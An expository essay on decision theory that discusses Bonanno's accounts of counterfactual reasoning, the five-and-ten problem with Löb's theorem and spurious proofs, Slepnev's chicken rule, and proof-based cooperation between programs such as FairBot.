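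### Suppositions and closest states

Some game theorists instead add the missing information to the model. Bonanno describes two ways to do this, one of which is to include each player's dispositions to revise her beliefs. The model then specifies, for every state and every supposition, which states she would consider possible under that supposition. At the state where both give, for example, it might specify that if Nora supposed that she was keeping, she would suppose that the flatmate was keeping too.

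Logicians have worked out rules for revising beliefs coherently. If a supposition fits what Nora already believes, she should keep the states in which it is true and drop the rest. But the supposition that she keeps her pound conflicts with what she believes, and the rules then require little more than moving to some state where she keeps it. She may move to one where the flatmate gives or to one where the flatmate keeps, so she can give a definite answer, but the rules don't determine which.

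Many theorists add an independence condition to rule out one of them. When a player supposes that she chooses differently, she must not change which choices by the others she considers possible. They add this condition because the players choose separately, so Nora can't change the flatmate's choice by changing her own. Under this condition, giving is never rational.

The other way is to add objective counterfactuals, which are facts about what would really have happened. On the standard theory, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if Nora had kept, she would have got £3" is true if, of all the states in which she keeps, the one most similar to the actual state is one in which she gets £3. This lets us say that a state is causally possible even though Nora is certain it isn't actual. But it can be hard to say which state is most similar. Bonanno mentions a comic strip in which a father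 asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because a fire on the bridge is more likely than all his friends, many of them afraid of heights, going mad at once.

The facts may also be irrelevant to whether a choice is rational. Suppose that the other player is a computer that will copy Nora's choice, but she is sure that it will keep no matter what she does. In fact she would get £2 by giving and £1 by keeping. It would be unfair to call her irrational for keeping, since she expects to get nothing if she gives. Bonanno concludes that rationality depends on what she *believes* would happen, and that the two approaches are therefore nearly equivalent for games in which everyone moves once.

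In 2006, the economist Oliver Board used objective counterfactuals in this way. In his model, a player can rationally cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if she believes that the other player cooperates and would have defected if she had defected. She may be wrong about what the other player would have done. Board proved that his definition of rationality agrees with Aumann's exactly when players believe their choices are independent.

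Eduardo Zambrano proposed in 2004 that we should judge a player's choice by the beliefs she would have had if she had chosen differently. Strangely, this test can count a choice as rational even when it is a bad one given the beliefs she actually has. Suppose each of two players can yield or insist. A player gets 2 if both yield, 4 if only she insists, 1 if only she yields and 0 if both insist. Both insist, and she knows it, so she would do better to yield. But suppose that if she had yielded, she would have believed that the other player was yielding too. Insisting is better against someone who yields, so the test counts her insisting as rational.

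So the argument depends mainly on the independence condition. Bonanno doubts that rationality requires it. Aumann himself allows a third player to think that two others will probably act alike because they went to the same business school, even though neither influences the other. If that is reasonable, Nora may reasonably think the same about herself and her flatmate. This seems right about her beliefs, but unlike the third player, Nora is choosing one of the two acts she believes are correlated. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether she may count the flatmate's giving in favour of her own, and the business school example doesn't settle the question.

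### Beliefs from before the choice

Bonanno's own solution is to consider an earlier time, when Nora hasn't ruled anything out. In *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, Bonanno (2020) requires that, for every action available to a person, she considers possible at least one state in which she takes it. This requirement assumes something like the weak thesis.

With this rule, a material conditional is enough. In this sense, "if P then Q" means only "either not P, or Q", so it is true whenever P is false. In Bonanno's example, Bob is in a cold hotel bathroom and wants a hot shower. The left tap has no label, and the right tap has a "c", which Bob takes to stand for "cold". He considers two states possible. In one he turns the left tap and gets hot water, and in the other he turns the right tap and gets cold. "If I turn the left tap, I'll get hot water" is true in both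 states, and not merely because its "if" part is always false, since he turns the left tap in one of them. So he rationally turns the left tap. He gets cold water, because he is in Italy, where the "c" stands for "caldo", which means "hot".

Once Bob has decided on the left tap, he considers only one of the two states possible. "If I turn the right tap, I'll get hot water" is true in that state simply because he doesn't turn the right tap there, and so is "if I turn the right tap, the hotel will collapse". Bonanno therefore reads Bob's statement at this stage, "if I were to turn the right tap, I would get cold water", as a report of what Bob believed before he decided. After he turns the left tap, unless the water surprises him, "if I had turned the right tap, I would have got cold water" will report the same belief.

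This is a sensible account of why people can talk about the options they have rejected. Bob has learnt nothing about plumbing by deciding, so he has no reason to change his mind about the right tap. It also means that if Nora was sure before choosing that the flatmate would give, she can still say after giving that she would have got £3 by keeping.

But suppose that before choosing, Nora considered only two states possible, the one where both give and the one where both keep. Her beliefs were then "if I give, I'll get £2" and "if I keep, I'll get £1", and giving was rational. Going back to an earlier time makes her conditionals meaningful but doesn't determine which ones she should have had. Bonanno's 2020 paper settles this by assuming independence, which means that if a person thinks she may take one action in certain circumstances, she must think she may take any other action in the same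 circumstances. This excludes Nora's second set of beliefs, which Bonanno had earlier called farfetched but not necessarily irrational.

The paper defends the assumption with a story adapted from the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but not if he has to die for it, and he is sure he isn't one. Then a friend tells him about a study in which all the psychopaths were sure they weren't psychopaths, but only some of the other people were. If 1% of people are psychopaths and 10% of the rest are sure that they aren't, the chance that Paul is one rises to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9%. He decides not to press. The friend adds that all the psychopaths in the study chose to press, so Paul's decision not to press shows that he isn't one, and he should press after all.

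Bonanno takes this circle as a strong sign that people shouldn't treat their own beliefs or decisions as evidence while they deliberate. But the merchant in Damascus was in a similar circle, and it didn't follow that his plans weren't evidence of where Death had gone. An onlooker with the same information as Paul would also arrive at his 9%. The story shows that using such evidence may leave a person without a stable choice. That is a reason to want a theory that excludes the evidence, but not to think the evidence is bad.

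The approach has other drawbacks, which Bonanno accepts. Someone who doesn't know what she is about to choose can't know that her choice will be rational. She also has no probabilities for her own acts, and so none for whole states, since each state includes an act. She can say how likely an outcome is if she takes a certain action, but she can't assign a probability to the statement "if I take this action, that will happen".

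Theorists can do without counterfactuals even in games with several moves. *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games* (Bonanno 2018) studies games in which the players take turns and see every earlier move. Its models include only the moves that players make and what each believes when her turn comes. Bonanno proves, at least for games in which nobody moves twice, that if the player at each turn is rational, has no false beliefs and is certain what would follow each of her possible moves, then the play is one that a Nash equilibrium could produce. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player would gain by departing alone.

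Bonanno (2021), in *Rational play in games*, asks why we need to know what would have happened at all. In one example, two players leave things as they are because each expects a third player to respond badly to a change. They expect different responses, so at least one of them is wrong, but the third player never has to move. She benefits from their uncertainty and would refuse to say what she would have done. If we only want to explain what the first two did, their beliefs seem enough. But the first two had to ask themselves what she would do, and it would be odd to say that neither could have been mistaken.

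### A program that takes the smaller sum

Nora doesn't know what she will choose until she has deliberated, so she can compare her options using the beliefs she had before choosing. A computer program that can read its own code may have no such period of uncertainty. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that standard probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth. A program's output is a logical consequence of its code and input. An ideal reasoner that knew both would therefore be certain of the output from the start. If that reasoner were the program itself, it would give probability zero to taking any other option before comparing its options.

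They illustrate the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. A program, A, can take either $5 or $10, and gets what it takes. It has its own code and the code of its simple universe. It compares its options by searching for a proof of a sentence of the form

"if A takes 5, it gets x, and if A takes 10, it gets y".

If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. If it finds none after a long search, it takes the 10. Since it would in fact get 10 by taking the 10, we would expect the search to fail.

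But the search succeeds, because the "if" is a material conditional. To see how, we need a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states it for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers in which one can also express claims about what those axioms prove. Write □P for "there is a proof of P". (The box stood for "necessarily" in the fatalist's argument.) Löb's theorem is that

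if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The theorem shows that a consistent system can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it can also prove. This may be surprising, since □P → P means only that if there is a proof of P, then P is true.

Now let P be the sentence "if A takes 5, it gets 5, and if A takes 10, it gets 0". The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. Then A, if it searches for long enough, finds a proof that 5 is better, and takes the 5.
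3. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the 10, so "if A takes 10, it gets 0" is true, because its first part is false.
5. So P is true. We have shown that if there is a proof of P, then P is true.
6. The system can carry out steps 1 to 5 itself, using A's code. It therefore proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, it proves P.
8. A finds the proof and takes the 5.

The conditional the program proved about taking the 10 is true, because the program doesn't take the 10. In the same way, it was true after Bob's decision that the hotel would collapse if he turned the right tap. The mistake is to use such a conditional to compare options. Demski and Garrabrant call the program's proof spurious. More thinking won't correct the mistake, because the proof is valid. Experience won't either, because the program never takes the 10 and so gets no data on what would happen if it did.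 Nora was in a similar position when she took box B every morning and never found out what was in A.

The argument depends partly on A taking the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 if it doesn't. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a fairer program, which looks for proofs about both options, shortest first, and takes whichever option looks better. In the simple universe it takes the 10, because there are very short proofs of what each option brings. But if we rewrite the universe's code to do the same thing in a more complicated way, these proofs get longer while spurious ones hardly do, so the program may find a spurious proof first.

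Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traces the problem to the program's knowledge of its own search order. The program needs this knowledge to get from "there is a proof" to "A will find that proof". If it would find "if A takes 10, it gets 0" before any other value for the 10, and can prove this, the argument works. It can't always know enough to do this for both options, because it could then prove both that it takes the 5 and that it takes the 10.

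Löb's theorem also causes trouble for the usual models of knowledge in game theory. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they contain self-referring sentences about what the agent knows or believes. For belief, a standard axiom is that the agent doesn't believe a contradiction. Equivalently, if the agent believes a contradiction, the contradiction is true. That has the form □P → P, so by Löb's theorem the logic proves the contradiction. This doesn't refute the four-state model of Nora and her flatmate, which contains no self-referring sentences. But if we added a program that reads its own code to such a model, we couldn't assume that the logic would stay consistent.

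### Taking any action one proves one won't take

In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev published a repair, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, based on a rule that he credits partly to Vladimir Nesov. The program has an imaginary device, an oracle, that tells it whether a given sentence has a proof of any length. It then follows three steps:

1. If there is a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once.
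2. Otherwise, it finds for each action a payoff that provably follows from taking it. If it can't do this for every action, it gives up.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is known as playing chicken with the universe. Suppose the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. If it proved that the program won't take the 10, the program would take the 10, making the proved statement false. So there is no such proof, and by the same argument there is no proof that the program won't take the 5. The first step therefore never determines what the program takes. Since a proof that the program takes the 5 would also give us a proof that it doesn't take the 10, the system can't prove in advance what the program will choose.

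This gets rid of the spurious proofs. The system can prove from the universe's code that if the program takes the 10, it gets 10. If the system also proved that the program gets 0 if it takes the 10, it could infer that the program doesn't take the 10, which we have just seen it can't prove. So the program finds only the correct figures, 5 and 10, and takes the 10.

Anyone who assumes that the system is sound can follow this reasoning and prove what the program will do, but the program's own system can't prove it. Similarly, while Nora is deliberating, her flatmate may be able to predict her choice with a certainty that she can't have.

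The weak thesis and the rule both keep every option open, but in different ways. According to the limited version of the thesis that survived earlier, Nora can't coherently be absolutely certain that she will take the train while leaving the choice to her deliberation. If she does become certain, she has stopped deliberating about it, and nothing makes her take the bus instead. Under the rule, the program stays ignorant of what it will do only because it would act against any prediction it made, as Bob did with the machine's predictions. Its designer relies on the system being sound and therefore never making such a prediction.

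That would be a bad rule for people, because their certainties don't come from a sound proof system. An honest official who followed it would accept a bribe as soon as she was certain that she would refuse it. Gallow gave better advice to someone who has heard a prophecy, which was to take the other option seriously but to consider its merits before choosing it.

Even for programs, Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the program seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. It also isn't clear that a program able to rewrite its own code would keep the rule. Yet Benson-Tilsen proves that one simple class of programs has no alternative. These programs have an oracle, and for each action they go through a list of possible payoffs and record the first that provably follows from taking it. If such a program could prove that it won't take an action, every payoff would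 provably follow from taking it, so the program would record the first payoff on the list. If each list started with a figure higher than any real payoff, an action that the program had proved it wouldn't take would look better than the others. The program would then take such an action, which amounts to playing chicken. Benson-Tilsen shows that only lists that start with the highest figure guarantee the best available payoff, whatever the payoffs turn out to be.

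This result is strong but covers only a narrow class, and no real program has an oracle. Slepnev notes that an earlier version without an oracle searched for proofs up to a fixed length, but the designer could not work out the right length from the description of the universe.

The rule also covers only what the program can prove. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number only immediately before choosing it, so a brain scan can show that it will take the 5. If the agent sees the scan and treats it as a proof, it will take the 10, and the scan will be misleading. If it doesn't treat the scan as a proof, the rule doesn't apply, and the agent is practically certain, before comparing the 5 and the 10, that it will take the 5.

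### Rare and unpredictable choices

Most real reasoning uses probabilities instead of proofs, so the obvious counterpart of the rule is to take any action that has a probability of zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework this may leave those actions with only an infinitesimal probability. The ratio is then defined, but not necessarily a sensible guide.

Demski and Garrabrant give an example of how such a comparison can go wrong. A robot is confident that it almost always takes the left-hand path. It reasons that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and then it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. So going right looks terrible, and it goes left. If this is its only reason for always going left, something has gone wrong, since the right-hand path itself may be perfectly good. The same problem arose with Nora's credence of 0.002, because a small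 credence in an option may come entirely from unusual ways of ending up with it.

The proof-based rule has a similar weakness. Suppose that the $10 note becomes worthless if there is a proof that the program won't take it. There is no such proof, so the note is good. But although the rule keeps the 10 open as an option, the program can prove, by another use of Löb's theorem, that it would take the 10 only if there were such a proof, in which case it would be playing chicken. The note would then be worthless, so the program takes the 5.

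Demski and Garrabrant also discuss making the agent try each action now and then, at moments it can't predict. One way is to have it take a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do. If it faces similar choices often enough, it will learn what each action leads to, which would have saved Nora from always taking box B. However, an action may have different results when it is unpredictable than when it is habitual. They imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single unpredictable theft might go well for the guard, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but an applicant who regularly chose to steal wouldn't get the job.

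People seem to manage without any of this. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This prediction is absurd but harmless, because it makes the worse option look bad, whereas the program's absurd prediction makes the better option look bad. Demski and Garrabrant think that people must be doing something here that nobody yet understands. Part of the explanation may be that people normally know they will take the $10 because they have already compared the two sums, so their knowledge comes too late to distort the comparison.

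### When the other player is a copy

Löb's theorem can also help programs to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's code before they choose. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. Let P be "both cooperate". If there is a proof of P, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself, which makes P true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and both cooperate. As Levine explains, they needn't be exact copies, and if the system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

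Real programs can't search for proofs forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) presents a proof that a program which checks only proofs up to a certain length will still cooperate with its own copy if the limit is high enough. Levine lists finding an explicit figure for that limit as an open problem.

In the five-and-ten problem a self-fulfilling proof led to the worse option, but here one leads to a good outcome. The difference is that FairBot's proof is about what both programs do, and FairBot cooperates without comparing the result with what it would have got by defecting. Its designers made that comparison when they considered how different programs would do.

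Slepnev's program does compare its options, and it cooperates with an exact copy too. Because the two copies have the same code, the program can prove that they both get 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Getting 3 isn't part of the comparison, because the copies would have to act differently, which their code rules out. The program therefore treats the copies as acting alike whichever option it takes. For the same reason, it takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

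One might prefer a program that imagines replacing its choice with another, as we do when we look at the program from outside. In a discussion of *On decision-prediction fixed points*, someone remarks that even if you know what move a noughts-and-crosses program will make, you can still ask what would happen if it made a different one. This works because you can substitute another move and leave everything else unchanged. The same substitution works for the five-and-ten problem, where replacing "5" with "10" in the program's output immediately gives the right answer.

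With two copies, though, you have to decide whether to replace the output of one or both. If you change one copy's output from "cooperate" to "defect", that copy gets 3. If you change both, each gets 1. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent should treat its exact copies as fully under its control and similar agents as much less so, but they leave open how that would work.
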